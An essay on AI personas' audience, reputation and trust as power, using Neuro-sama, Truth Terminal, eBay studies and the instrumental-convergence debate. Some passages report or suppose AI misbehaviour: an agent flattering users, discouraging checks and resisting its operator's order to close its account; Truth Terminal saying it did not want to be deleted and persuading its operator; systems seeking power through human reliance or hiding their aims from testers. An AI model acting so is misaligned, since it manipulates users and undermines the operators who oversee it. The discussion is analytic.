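# Reputation, audience and trust as a source of power for AI agents

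## When do audience, reputation and trust count as power?

According to TechRadar's *Twitch’s most subscribed streamer is not human*, an animated AI character called Neuro-sama became the most-subscribed streamer on the livestreaming site Twitch in January 2026. It had more than 160,000 active subscriptions, while the top human streamer had about 74,000. The subscriptions are to the channel of Vedal987, the programmer who created Neuro-sama and runs it on a large language model, according to PCGamesN.

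Politicians, firms and celebrities have long drawn power from audience, reputation and trust. AI systems now have some of each. To decide whether that amounts to power, and whose power it is, we need to distinguish several things that people conflate in ordinary talk about "Neuro-sama".

The *persona* is the named character an audience meets, with its voice, history and manner, whatever model produces it. The *weights* are the trained numbers that make up one model version, and an engineer can copy, replace or retire them while the persona continues. The *operator* is the person or company that runs the AI and holds its accounts, keys and contracts, here Vedal987. An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, such as posting, buying or running code, rather than only answering questions. A character that keeps a live broadcast going for hours is a modest example.

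The parts can come from different places. According to Ocho (2026), in *N3on Launches 24/7 AI-Generated Stream of Himself*, a human streamer announced that September that an AI version of himself would stream without end, "powered by GPT-6 Astra". The persona was his own and the weights were OpenAI's. (He then told viewers that it was not AI at all.)

An agent's *audience* is the people it can reach because they chose to follow or use it. Its *reputation* is what people believe about it from its record, even if they have never dealt with it. *Trust* is people's willingness to act on its word, or to let it act, without checking. *Social capital* is all three together, seen as a stock that someone can build up and use.

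Audience, reputation and trust can each exist without the others. Someone can watch Neuro-sama every evening without trusting it to choose their pension. A bookkeeping agent that pays a small firm's invoices might have no followers, yet the owner lets it use the bank account unsupervised. A new customer might think well of a translation agent because it has two thousand good ratings on an online marketplace, before relying on it for anything.

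*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a framework for handing tasks to AI agents, defines reputation as the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability, and trust as a private threshold that each delegator sets for the task at hand. An agent with an excellent record can still fall short of that threshold when the stakes are high, and it can inflate that record by accepting only easy, low-risk jobs. The paper also defines trust as a degree of belief, which is not quite the same as a threshold. The definition above is based on what people do, because a belief has no effect unless someone acts on it. In this framework, delegators monitor and verify the work of agents they trust less closely.

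### From standing to power

Here, power means the ability to change what happens, and a resource is anything that increases it. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) gives a more precise definition, in which an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. Money, energy and computing power ("compute") are the usual examples of resources because they widen that range whatever the agent's goals are.

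Tarsney also gives an example that fits trust better than money. A group of friends ordering a pizza are all so meek that if any one of them suggested different toppings, the rest would go along. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the pizza, though none has money or force that the others lack. This power consists entirely in how the others would respond, so it lasts only as long as they stay meek.

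An AI adviser can be in much the same position. Let *reliance*, r, be the share of a person's decisions that follow the AI's advice, and suppose the person would otherwise pick some option with probability p. By recommending for or against that option, the adviser can set the probability anywhere from (1 − r)p to (1 − r)p + r, a range of width r. If p is 50%, an adviser with reliance of 0.1 can set the probability anywhere from 45% to 55%, and one with reliance of 0.9 can set it anywhere from 5% to 95%. An adviser can gain this influence without becoming any cleverer. The model is a simplification, since real users resist strange advice.

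The central point of *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) is that even an AI that only gives advice comes to act on the world, as fast as the person taking the advice stops questioning it. A check at launch may show that no single answer could do much harm, but later conversations change how much harm an answer could do.

Audience and reputation work less directly. An agent's audience determines how many people it can reach, and its reputation affects who gives it access. Either counts as power only to the extent that it changes what someone does, even if the change is only paying for a subscription.

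### What makes it capital

Calling standing "capital" implies that it accumulates and that someone holds it and can use it or exchange it for other things. This is a stronger claim than saying that standing is useful.

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent's reputation using its level F, which is how favorable its evaluations are, and its maturity M, which is how much evidence supports them. The volume of business that customers entrust to the agent, v(F, M), rises with both, so a perfect score from four thousand customers brings in more business than a perfect score from four. Reputation can also reinforce itself. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "reputation capture", in which agents with an established reputation attract more interactions, those interactions generate more reputation signals, and the agents' position becomes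 entrenched regardless of the quality of their work.

In the model of Gatta and colleagues, an honest agent uses its good reputation to attract business, and keeps that reputation through continued effort. It could also exchange the reputation for gain by taking some of the value customers have entrusted to it, which would ruin its record and force it to start again from a worse position. Both are forms of *conversion*, which means using social capital to obtain money, labor, political influence or access.

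AI strains the analogy because it is unclear who holds the social capital. Gatta and colleagues say that "the agent or the entity controlling it" can cash in on a reputation. This vagueness reflects the markets they study, where anyone can easily create a new identity. Customers attach the record to an identity, but the proceeds may go to a controller they cannot see. The *bearer* of social capital is whichever of the persona, weights, account or operator keeps it when they separate. People disagree about which of these the AI "really" is, but a subscription to Vedal987's channel stays with that channel regardless.

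### Would an AI seek standing?

Companies and celebrities also have social capital, and we don't need a special theory to explain why they want it. The AI case is different because of an argument about agents whose goals nobody knows. Some things, such as staying in existence or having more resources, help with a very wide range of final goals. An agent that plans competently will notice this, so we should expect many capable agents to pursue those things, whatever else they are trying to do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known statement of this *instrumental convergence* thesis in 2012.

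Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) applies the thesis to systems that plan strategically towards goals their designers did not intend. Carlsmith lists social influence as a useful resource alongside money, compute, energy and skilled labor, and counts efforts to "increase human reliance on them" as a possible form of power-seeking. His small-scale example is a hide-and-seek game in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI players. The hiders earned reward only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. Both teams learned to take control of the movable blocks and ramps, which were the resources in the game. Carlsmith acknowledges that it is unclear how much planning the players did.

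Tarsney tests the thesis formally, modeling ignorance of an agent's goals by drawing its utility function (a score for each possible outcome) at random, with no outcome favored in advance. Such an agent is more likely to choose one position over another if it offers all the same prospects and more. If the added prospects widen the range in every direction, the agent chooses that position with probability 1. With a good deal of idealization, gaining money, energy or compute moves an agent to such a position.

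Real options rarely line up so neatly, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power will predict what a random agent chooses. The proof works for three or more outcomes, so suppose there are four. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome does better with the first option, which guarantees success, than with the second, which gives it a 5/6 chance. An agent that only wants to bring about one outcome does better with the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. We cannot say which option a random agent is more likely to choose without knowing something about its goals.

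Reputation seems to involve many trade-offs. For example, a large audience gives an agent reach but also puts it under observation, and Carlsmith notes that power-seeking is harder once humans have detected it and are trying to stop it. The instrumental convergence argument does not settle whether an agent with unknown goals would rather be famous or unnoticed. Tarsney finds the argument more predictive where an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and much less predictive in a world with many other parties, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options. Reputation mostly falls under the second case, since it matters only where other parties have choices to make.

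Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to an earlier step, the inference that an agent will do something because it would help the agent achieve its goals. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank tomorrow, even with no risk of getting caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An argument for catastrophe must also show that many agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

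Defenders of the argument answer that AI systems may lack such scruples, because training rewards stand-ins for what people want and the resulting goals can generalize badly to new situations. Thorstad replies that the known examples involve very simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that collected keys and ignored the chests they opened, and that language models understand morality far better than those systems do. When asked whether it would give every living human tumors to speed up cancer research, GPT-4o refused and gave sensible reasons. This is weak evidence because, as Carlsmith had already pointed out, a sophisticated system would understand what its testers were looking for whether or not it shared their aims.

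Thorstad's mathematical objection is stronger. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, for most ways of shuffling rewards among possible states, keeping options open tends to be the better policy, and shutdown leaves an agent with no options. Thorstad imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless internal states that an agent can enter but never leave. By the same theorem, most agents would then tend to go to Dreamland. Either that prediction is right and the danger has an easy fix, or it is absurd and counting options is a poor way to predict how a trained agent will behave. Tarsney's random agents depend on a similar shuffling assumption, and Tarsney concedes that the paper does not show that real AI systems have anything like random goals.

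Thorstad's objection does only limited damage to the case for counting audience, reputation and trust as power. Thorstad grants that most people sometimes pursue money and other forms of power, and an AI agent could build a good reputation in the same ordinary way, without intending to harm anyone. But the usefulness of reputation does not by itself support the claim that capable AI systems will seek it at other people's expense. That claim would need evidence about particular systems and how their developers trained them.

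### Influence that nobody seeks

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could lose influence even if no AI wants power. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human labor and thought. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and pay for labor has stayed near 60% of GDP for over a century. If AI systems take over the work, people lose the income they spend and the leverage behind their votes. Each system then drifts away from human interests, and changes in the economy can push politics and culture in the same direction.

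Kulveit and colleagues' discussion of culture bears most directly on audience and trust. Patience, affection and understanding are scarce among humans, and AI companions, therapists and advisers can supply them cheaply. As more social life runs through such systems, people give up more by staying out. In government, politicians may come to ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and even what the law is. Each of these steps can be voluntary and sensible on its own. Kulveit and colleagues say the process needs no deliberate power grab by AI systems, because companies, states and individuals already have their own reasons to advance it.

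A persona can also spread by itself. "Sydney" was a volatile, sometimes hostile character that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then get models from other companies to act the same way.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could notice this happening and still struggle to stop it, because the remedies undermine one another. For instance, if a state supports citizens whose work nobody needs, they come to depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios of this kind take uninterrupted technological progress for granted. That seems fair, but it makes the argument conditional on such progress rather than refuting it. The best support Kulveit and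 colleagues offer is that states that live on oil revenue, and so need their taxpayers less, have tended to answer to them less. This is a historical parallel, and nobody has yet measured the same effect from AI.

People can defer to an AI without losing much, as when they let it plan a train journey. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, does not count deference alone as disempowerment. That depends on whether the person ends up with, say, a distorted picture of reality or value judgments that are not authentically their own.

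### Having standing and using it

These arguments concern three different claims, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence for another. The claim that *an AI has standing* is about other people, who follow it, think well of it or act on its word. Subscriber counts, ratings and measured reliance can establish this claim, which can be true even if the AI has no goals. The claim that *an AI uses standing for its own ends* is about the system's planning, namely that it pursues something its operator did not intend and uses people's trust to get it. The dispute over instrumental convergence is about how often to expect this. The claim that *an operator uses the AI's standing* is about a person or company, and Neuro-sama's subscriptions and N3on's announcement are evidence of nothing beyond it. Gradual disempowerment can happen even if no AI has ends of its own, as long as people rely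 on AI systems and somebody finds that reliance useful.

It can be hard to tell whether an agent is using its audience for its operator or for itself. An operator might instruct an agent to grow an audience and make money, without specifying how. The agent might learn to flatter users, or to discourage them from checking its work, because doing so increases subscriptions and revenue. Its influence over those users would then serve the operator's goal through means the operator never chose. The subscriber count would look the same if the agent had begun to pursue the audience for itself. The difference would become visible if the operator told the agent to close the account or send its users elsewhere, and the agent resisted.

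## What decides how much a good name can be exchanged for?

A subscription to Vedal987's channel has a price, so it is easy to see what Neuro-sama's reputation brings in, but most reputation has no price attached. A persona with a million followers might get ten thousand of them to buy a book, or almost none, and we can't tell which from the follower count alone. The problem is the same whether an operator or an agent asks them to buy, and economists and sociologists were writing about it long before AI personas had followers.

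### Theories of conversion

In *The Forms of Capital* (1986), the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu distinguishes economic capital (money and property) from cultural capital (education, taste and skill) and social capital. By social capital, Bourdieu means the people someone can call on because they belong to the same family, club or circle. This is narrower than audience, reputation and trust taken together, since most of a streamer's audience has never met the streamer. But Bourdieu also observes that people with a great name "are known to more people than they know".

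People can convert each kind of capital into the others, but this takes work, which Bourdieu measures in labor-time. A rich person who wants influential friends cannot simply pay them when the need arises, but has to spend years on visits, favors and well-chosen gifts, apparently for their own sake, so that the friends feel gratitude rather than debt. The relationship depends on hiding the exchange, but that also makes the investment risky. Nobody wrote the obligation down, so the friends can decline to honor it, which Bourdieu calls the risk of ingratitude. Similarly, fans who have enjoyed years of free broadcasts may feel they owe the streamer something, but none of them has to pay.

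An AI persona can be patient with little effort, which saves most of this labor time, but people who know how little effort it takes may value that patience less.

The American sociologist Talcott Parsons treats influence as something like a currency in *Sobre el Concepto de Influencia*, an essay first published in English in 1963 as *The Concept of Influence*. He lists four ways to get people to do something: make them an offer, threaten them, appeal to their sense of duty, or persuade them that it would be good for them. Money is the general-purpose means of making offers, and influence is the general-purpose means of persuading. People accept a banknote, which is useless in itself, because they expect others to accept it. Similarly, they accept an influential person's word without checking the facts behind it. Gold once backed money, and Parsons thinks group solidarity backs influence,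 since people most readily believe someone they see as "one of us".

If influence is a currency, people can spend it. Parsons says that opinion leaders use up some of their influence whenever they win support for something, so they should choose carefully when to use it. His example of waste is the boy who cried wolf. The total amount of influence can also grow, as the money supply does when banks lend out deposits. Members of a voluntary association lend it their names, and its leaders use those combined names to support causes that no member approved in detail. Like a bank, the association would fail if everyone demanded a strict accounting at once.

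The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1974 that trust has economic value because it saves people the trouble of checking one another's word. But he thought there was no proper market in it, because anyone who has to buy trust already has reason to doubt what they are getting.

Bourdieu agrees with Arrow that an open purchase would spoil what is bought, but he describes how people get around this by buying slowly and in disguise. He disagrees more sharply with Parsons. Bourdieu compares conversion to the conservation of energy, with every gain in one area requiring a loss in another, whereas Parsons thinks a society can create new influence the way banks create credit.

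Unlike money, which is gone once spent, influence can grow when it is used. The boy who cried wolf lost his because he lied, but a true warning would have increased it. Baldwin's *Money and Power* (1971) offers a more careful version of the currency analogy, in which "moneyness" is a matter of degree. A resource is more like money the more reliably it works, the more things it can obtain and the more people accept it. Even cash has limits, since a French vending machine won't take an American quarter, and a reputation for honesty can sometimes serve a buyer almost as well as cash. Reputation also has no unit. *Language and the "Family" of Generalized Symbolic Media* (2001) argues that money is a misleading model for influence partly because other symbolic media don't measure value as money does. To estimate what a reputation is worth in dollars, we have to look at what people do when someone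 who has it asks them for something.

### The return on one request

For a single request, a rough estimate is:

**net gain = people reached × share who respond × value per response − future standing lost by asking**

Suppose a persona recommends an online course to 100,000 followers, and its operator earns $10 on each sale. If 2% of the followers buy it, the operator makes $20,000. But if the pitch also drives away 1,000 followers who would each have eventually brought in another $5, the operator loses $5,000 in future income, leaving a net gain of $15,000.

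Doubling either the response share or the value of a sale would raise the net gain to $35,000. Doubling the audience would raise it only to $30,000, because a larger audience also has more people to drive away. Doubling the loss would reduce the net gain to $10,000.

The operator knows roughly how many people will see the message and exactly what a sale pays, but the response share could easily be several times higher or lower than expected. The operator would gain a net $95,000 at a 10% share, break even at 0.5%, and lose $4,000 at 0.1%. The result is therefore most sensitive to the response share, which is also the factor that depends most on trust.

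The loss term is the hardest to observe, but in *Reputation Burning*, Cheng and Zhang (2025) estimated part of it for human influencers, using 85,669 YouTube videos by 861 English-speaking beauty and lifestyle influencers. They weighted the data to make sponsored and ordinary videos comparable, and found that a sponsored video reduced an influencer's subscriber count by 0.19% on average, relative to an ordinary one. In the example above, that would be a loss of 190 followers, worth $950, which is far less than the $5,000 assumed.

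One sponsored video does little harm, but if each one had the same effect, an influencer who posted one every week for a year would end up with about 9% fewer subscribers than otherwise. The estimate leaves out people who stay subscribed but believe less of what they hear. Larger channels lost a larger share of their subscribers, and the gap in likes and comments between their sponsored and ordinary videos was wider. The study is observational, so the weighting could correct only for differences that Cheng and Zhang had data on.

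### What it would cost to do without the following

The operator could have advertised the course instead. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that advertising costs $10 per thousand people reached and that 0.2% of the strangers who see an advert buy the course. Anyone could then reach 100,000 strangers for $1,000, so for reach alone, the following is worth no more than that per request.

In this example, followers buy ten times as often as strangers because they believe the persona. To make the same 2,000 sales through adverts, the operator would have to spend $10,000 to reach a million strangers, leaving a profit of $10,000. Selling to followers made $15,000, so the persona's real advantage over an unknown seller with an advertising budget is $5,000, a third of what it first appeared to be.

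The cost of replacing a following with advertising limits what the following is worth only if advertising could get the same result. There may not be a million strangers interested in the course, and some requests, such as asking people to hand over the management of their savings, hardly work as adverts at all. A following is worth most relative to its size when it provides trust that advertising can't buy.

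### The price of a good name on eBay

To measure belief separately from reach, researchers need to compare sellers with the same goods and exposure but different records. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) reports an experiment of this kind with John Swanson, a coauthor who sold vintage postcards on the auction site. Over 2,000 more people had rated Swanson's established identity positively than negatively. He also created seven new identities with no ratings and gave their customers the same service.

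Swanson paired similar postcard lots, and one lot from each pair was assigned at random to the established identity. The two lots had the same starting price and information, but they went on sale in different weeks and with different page designs so that bidders would not notice the experiment. Resnick and colleagues discarded two pairs with mismatched starting prices, leaving 198.

The established identity sold 63% of its lots and the new ones sold 56%. After accounting for unsold lots, Resnick and colleagues estimated that buyers would pay the established seller 8.1% more, or about $1.23 on a lot at the median price of $14.99. The result is barely significant at the usual 5% level (one-sided p = 0.044), and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1% to about 19%, so the experiment is better evidence that a premium exists than of its size.

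Resnick and colleagues could not rule out that some or all of the premium came from bidders' own experience of the dealer rather than from public reputation. Of the 137 people who bid on the established identity's lots, 23 had left feedback for that identity before the experiment, compared with 13 of the 121 who bid on the new identities' lots.

Earlier studies had compared existing sellers, who also differed in their goods and sales skills. Resnick and colleagues review fifteen studies of eBay's ratings, nearly all of this kind, and the results vary widely. In one, golf-club sellers with more than 675 positive comments earned $45.76 more than new sellers, over 10% of the average price. Three others found that positive ratings had no effect.

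Buying from an unknown eBay seller carried little risk, which helps explain why a record built over thousands of sales earned a premium of only around 8%. Buyers were risking only about $15, and sellers received negative feedback just 1% of the time. In a 2003 working paper, also called *The Value of Reputation on eBay*, the same researchers put the premium at 7.6% and judged it reasonable given the risk. The published version says the data cannot settle whether the market rewards reputation too much or too little. A seller also collects the premium on every sale, so a small percentage can be worth a lot to a busy dealer.

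Resnick and colleagues point out that a good reputation has to earn at least what it costs to build, or honest sellers would not bother. Competition should keep the premium for a good reputation from rising far above that cost, because a large premium would attract more sellers to build good records. If AI agents can complete thousands of small jobs quickly and cheaply, good records could become common and the premium could shrink. Bourdieu similarly argues that the value of a university degree in the labor market depends on its scarcity.

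Checking can substitute for trust. Two of the studies that Resnick and colleagues review, on comic books and sports cards, found that a seller's record mattered less when a professional had graded the item. By the same logic, an AI agent's good name should be worth little for work that a customer can easily verify, such as code that either passes or fails its tests, and more for advice whose quality takes years to show.

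### What makes standing easier to convert

Two audiences of the same size can differ greatly in what they can provide. For Bourdieu, a person's social capital depends on how many people they can mobilize and how much capital each of those people has. In the invented example, 2,000 people brought in $10 each, and a single follower with $20,000 to invest could have matched them all. An agent with five hundred followers who run companies may be able to exchange its reputation for more than an agent with half a million school-age followers can. The first agent needs to persuade only a few people, but each of them can bargain over terms, and losing one would be a serious setback.

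A good name can also be exchanged for more when the request is close to the work that earned it. A firm that trusts its bookkeeping agent with the payroll would not ask it how to vote. This is Baldwin's point about the vending machine, applied to trust. Cheng and Zhang found that influencers lost fewer subscribers over sponsored content when it was close to what they usually posted, and when the sponsor's brand was less well known.

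Going by Arrow's argument, people probably grant less to someone they can see using a good reputation for gain. In support of this, a study from Hanken, a business school in Finland, found that influencers can gain trust by advising followers against buying certain products, and that their later recommendations then look less like paid ones. Because this kind of request can add to an influencer's standing, the loss term in the formula can be negative.

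Hiding the motive still isn't necessarily safe. In a second eBay experiment, Resnick and colleagues bought lots from some of Swanson's new identities to leave one or two complaints that the goods were not as described. Across 35 further pairs of lots, the identities with complaints sold 14 and those without sold 16, a difference that could easily be chance. Resnick and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that bidders looked only at the overall score and never clicked through to the complaints. They cite another study in which the percentage of negative ratings began to affect prices only after eBay started displaying it in 2003. An operator who conceals a persona's sponsors may likewise lose very little until a platform starts labeling sponsored posts, and then lose a lot at once.

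## How much money does an AI persona's audience bring in?

In October 2024 Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on the social network X, became known as the first AI millionaire. Its fortune consisted mostly of joke cryptocurrencies that strangers had sent it, which are harder to spend than ordinary money. The *paper value* of a token holding is the number of tokens times the latest market price. An AI's operator can only withdraw what buyers will pay when the operator tries to sell, and for an obscure token that can be a small fraction of the paper value.

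### Truth Terminal's first $50,000

Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in New Zealand, had set two copies of Anthropic's Claude model talking to each other endlessly. In one conversation they made up a religion about "goatse", an obscene image from the early web. According to Pirate Wires, Ayrey then tried to train an AI copy of himself on his own chats with Claude, but a coding mistake filled the training data with the messages that Claude had refused to go along with. The resulting model made crude jokes, sought attention, was keen on the goatse religion and said it did not want to be deleted.

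Pirate Wires dates the X account to July 2024, while The Information reports that Ayrey released the bot in the spring. Both publications report that the bot had only a few dozen followers when Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, started following it. The two were negotiating within the first week. The bot asked for money for a processor, "AI tunings" and financial security, and Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin.

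The account had 8,000 followers by the end of that week, so the gift came to about $6 per follower, but this average is meaningless because one man gave all of it. The gift is an extreme case of Bourdieu's point about wealthy contacts. It is also a poor guide to what a typical persona with 8,000 followers could raise, since few will have a billionaire in the audience.

### The GOAT token

Around 10 October 2024, an anonymous developer created a token called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, on Pump.fun, a site where anyone can launch a cryptocurrency. It was a *memecoin*, a token based on a joke, with no other use, which people buy hoping that others will want it later. Truth Terminal had been posting about "Goatseus Maximus" and endorsed the token. The Information reports that Ayrey did not prompt the endorsement. Unchained reports that on 12 October the bot publicly shared a cryptocurrency wallet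 address, and people sent it about 1.93 million GOAT.

Published figures for the wallet range from half a million dollars to $43 million, mostly because they were taken at different times and count different things. Arkham, a firm that tracks cryptocurrency wallets, published the earliest detailed figure in *Terminal Of Truths* (2024). Lazar's *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* (2024) gives the date on which the GOAT alone passed $1 million, and Vasileva's *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal* (2025) gives the highest total.

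| Date | What the figure counts | Paper value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | 1.93 million GOAT, plus a few other tokens | $656,000 | Arkham |
| 20 October 2024 | The same GOAT, at $0.52 each | $1.0 million | Lazar |
| 24 October 2024 | The same GOAT ($1.4 million), plus other tokens ($8 million) | $9.4 million | Unchained |
| Late January 2025 | More than 500 kinds of token | $43 million | Vasileva |

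The number of GOAT tokens hardly changed during October, so the rise from $635,000 to $1.4 million was almost entirely due to price. The other $8 million came from new donations, the largest of which was a token called SCOOP. According to Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding* (2024), fans had searched the logs of the two Claudes' conversations and found a plan for a token, half of which was to go to a character called Tim. Somebody created the token and sent that half to Truth Terminal. The allocation was worth more than $7 million on paper one morning and $4.4 million later the same day, although nobody had taken anything out of the wallet.

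Many of the people who sent these tokens were using Truth Terminal's audience to promote their own coins, and did not necessarily like the bot. Blockworks compares the wallet to a billboard. Anyone with a coin to promote could send some to the address, where the many people watching the wallet would see its name. Many of the senders had just created the coins themselves, at almost no cost.

### Why the wallet's owner could not simply sell

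Small tokens of this kind usually trade against a *pool*, a pot of tokens and money from which a program buys and sells automatically. In the most common design, a pool with T tokens and M dollars sets the price at M/T and adjusts it after each trade so that T × M stays the same. Ignoring fees, someone who sells q tokens to the pool receives

**M × q / (T + q)**

which is always less than M, however many tokens they sell.

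Suppose a pool holds 50 million tokens and $500,000, so each token costs one cent, and an AI's wallet holds another 500 million tokens, worth $5 million on paper. These numbers are invented, but a wallet that holds half of a token's supply, as with SCOOP, is in a similar position. If the operator sold the wallet's tokens to the pool, they would bring in about $455,000, or 9% of their paper value, and the price would fall by more than 99%. To raise more, the operator would have to find new buyers while everyone else was learning that the token's most famous holder had sold.

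GOAT was a better asset than most of the wallet's other tokens. Lazar guessed in late October that enough people were trading it for the wallet to sell much of its holding without moving the price much. Three months later, Vasileva wrote that selling the whole wallet quickly would essentially kill the projects behind the tokens. More than half of the wallet's $43 million was in 90,000 BORI tokens, valued at over $25 million.

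The documented withdrawal is a private sale of 15 million Fartcoin to an anonymous buyer on 21 January 2025. The wallet had received a large amount of this token, which other people had based on the bot's posts. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* reports that the buyer had to agree not to resell in a way that would affect the market price. Fartcoin was trading at $1.45 two days later, which would have made the tokens worth about $21.8 million. Vasileva does not give the sale price, and buyers who accept such restrictions normally want a discount, so $21.8 million is best treated as a rough upper limit on the proceeds. The sale probably still brought in far more than Andreessen's gift, as it would have even at a 99% discount.

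Some of the proceeds went back into GOAT, which brought Truth Terminal's holding to around 0.5% of the supply but proved a poor investment. GOAT peaked at $1.35, and by August 2026 CoinGecko's *Goatseus Maximus* page showed it 99% lower, with all the tokens in existence worth about $14 million. The original 1.93 million GOAT would have been worth $2.6 million at the peak and about $27,000 in August 2026, less than Andreessen's bitcoin was worth on the day he gave it. The enlarged holding, if the wallet still had it, would have been worth about $71,000 by then.

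### Who got the money, and who decided

Ayrey controlled the wallet. In October 2024, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*, he said that he was managing it for the time being and would not change its holdings until there was a transparent way to make decisions. Lazar describes him as the bot's agent, acting after consulting it. By the time of the Fartcoin sale, Ayrey had set up a foundation, and he and its finance committee agreed to the deal together. The foundation could spend the money on staff, grants and computer chips. Money from the bot's fame therefore paid for labor and compute, but people decided how much of each to buy.

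It is harder to tell how much the bot contributed. Ayrey said that it wrote all its posts itself. But in an interview with Agnew, *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he explained that he chose among possible continuations of its text and steered it towards the novel ones. He also said that the model had persuaded him with its humor to act on its behalf. If that is true, the bot had some influence over its operator as well as its audience, though he could still refuse.

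People also gave Ayrey himself 1.25 million GOAT, worth over $800,000 on paper in late October 2024. He said he had passed some tokens on to friends and AI researchers and had not traded since the excitement began.

Traders stood to gain much more. At its peak, GOAT was worth about $1.3 billion on paper, and the tokens first sent to Truth Terminal were about 0.2% of the supply. The rest belonged to people who owed the bot nothing. Traders also gained, on a smaller scale, from a conversation between Truth Terminal and Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. When Armstrong asked whether Truth Terminal wanted its own wallet, it replied by asking what species "Russell" was. Traders guessed that it meant Armstrong's dog, and the price of an existing token called RUSSELL jumped, benefiting those who already held it.

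It is unclear how much of this was due to the persona's audience. Lazar points to swarms of automated accounts on X that look for popular memes and promote coins based on them, so many of the buyers may never have followed Truth Terminal. Shortly before GOAT, somebody launched a coin in honor of another AI account, Fi, and it did not take off. A fair estimate of what an AI persona can expect from a memecoin would have to include accounts like Fi, which don't get profiled.

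Truth Terminal had about a quarter of a million followers by the time Pirate Wires profiled it in 2025. By then Ayrey had added a filter to reduce its dealings with cryptocurrency promoters, who had constantly pestered it. It had once posted about a token because an account threatened to throw it into a bathtub with a microwave. Cryptocurrency promotion had made the bot rich, so the filter limited its main proven source of income, though an audience that large could bring in money in other ways.

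### Neuro-sama's income

Twitch's rates are public, so we can estimate what Neuro-sama's channel earns from its viewers. A basic subscription costs $5.99 a month in the United States, and Twitch gives the channel between 50% and 70% of subscription revenue, depending on the channel's terms. Viewers can also send *Bits*, tips worth one cent each to the streamer. When many payments arrive close together, Twitch displays a "hype train", a counter that rises through levels as the money comes in.

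Every December, on the anniversary of Neuro-sama's debut as a talking character, Vedal987 begins a *subathon*, a run of broadcasts that viewers can prolong by paying. The channel's income peaked during these events. The figures in the last column of the table come from applying Twitch's rates to the published counts.

| Period | Subscriptions | Bits | Estimated share for the channel |
|---|---|---|---|
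| 1 January 2025, about three hours | 84,904 | 1,201,225 | $266,000 to $368,000 |
| 23 December 2025, about two and a half hours | 118,989 | 1,000,073 | $366,000 to $509,000 |
| 5 January 2026, one hype train | 126,273 | 1,194,921 | $390,000 to $541,000 |
| January 2026, all active subscriptions at the peak | 343,215 | not counted | $1.03 million to $1.44 million |

The last row is one month's income from subscriptions, including those in the two rows above it, so adding the rows together would count some subscriptions twice. All the estimates use the American price. Viewers in many other countries pay less, which would lower the totals, and some viewers choose more expensive subscriptions, which would raise them. The more than one million Bits are worth only about $12,000, so nearly all the money comes from subscriptions.

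These bursts are a poor guide to an ordinary month. At the start of January 2026, the channel ranked first with roughly 162,000 active subscriptions, worth between $485,000 and $679,000 to it for the month. It had gained 118,989 subscriptions on 23 December, equal to almost three-quarters of the January count. Together, that winter's two hype trains account for about 71% of the later peak of 343,215 subscriptions. Viewers can buy subscriptions in bulk as gifts for others in the chat, so a rise of 100,000 does not mean that 100,000 people each decided to pay. A gifted subscription also lapses after a month unless somebody pays again.

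Human helpers strongly influenced the timing. On 1 January 2025, the illustrator who designed Neuro-sama's avatar urged viewers on, and the video game *Valorant* was running a promotion that added one free subscription for every five that viewers gave away. The promotion supplied more than 18,000 of that day's subscriptions, about a fifth. The channel did not depend on it, since totals were higher the following winter, after the promotion had ended. But the record of 5 January 2026 followed promises by a human streamer, Camila, including one to commission a new avatar for Neuro-sama. Another attempt four days later, with Neuro-sama's "twin" Evil Neuro on screen, reached only level 72, compared with 126 for the record.

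The channel's everyday income also appears fairly steady. Ye and colleagues (2026) surveyed 334 Neuro-sama viewers and found that a larger share of them gave money than is usual among viewers of human VTubers, streamers who appear as animated characters. The amounts donated also varied less from one stream to the next. Most respondents watched almost daily, and 42% had paid at some point, though that figure is surely too high for the whole audience because keen fans are more likely to answer a survey like this. The channel seems to have a dependable base of small payments and a much larger spike each winter, which would account for the headline figures.

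The money goes to Vedal987, who owns the channel and decides what to do with it. He said in 2023 that running Neuro-sama had become his full-time job. Of the fans in the survey who had paid, more than three-quarters said they wanted both to show affection for Neuro-sama and to support Vedal987 and his work. Some of this income is therefore support for the programmer, and should not be attributed to the character alone.

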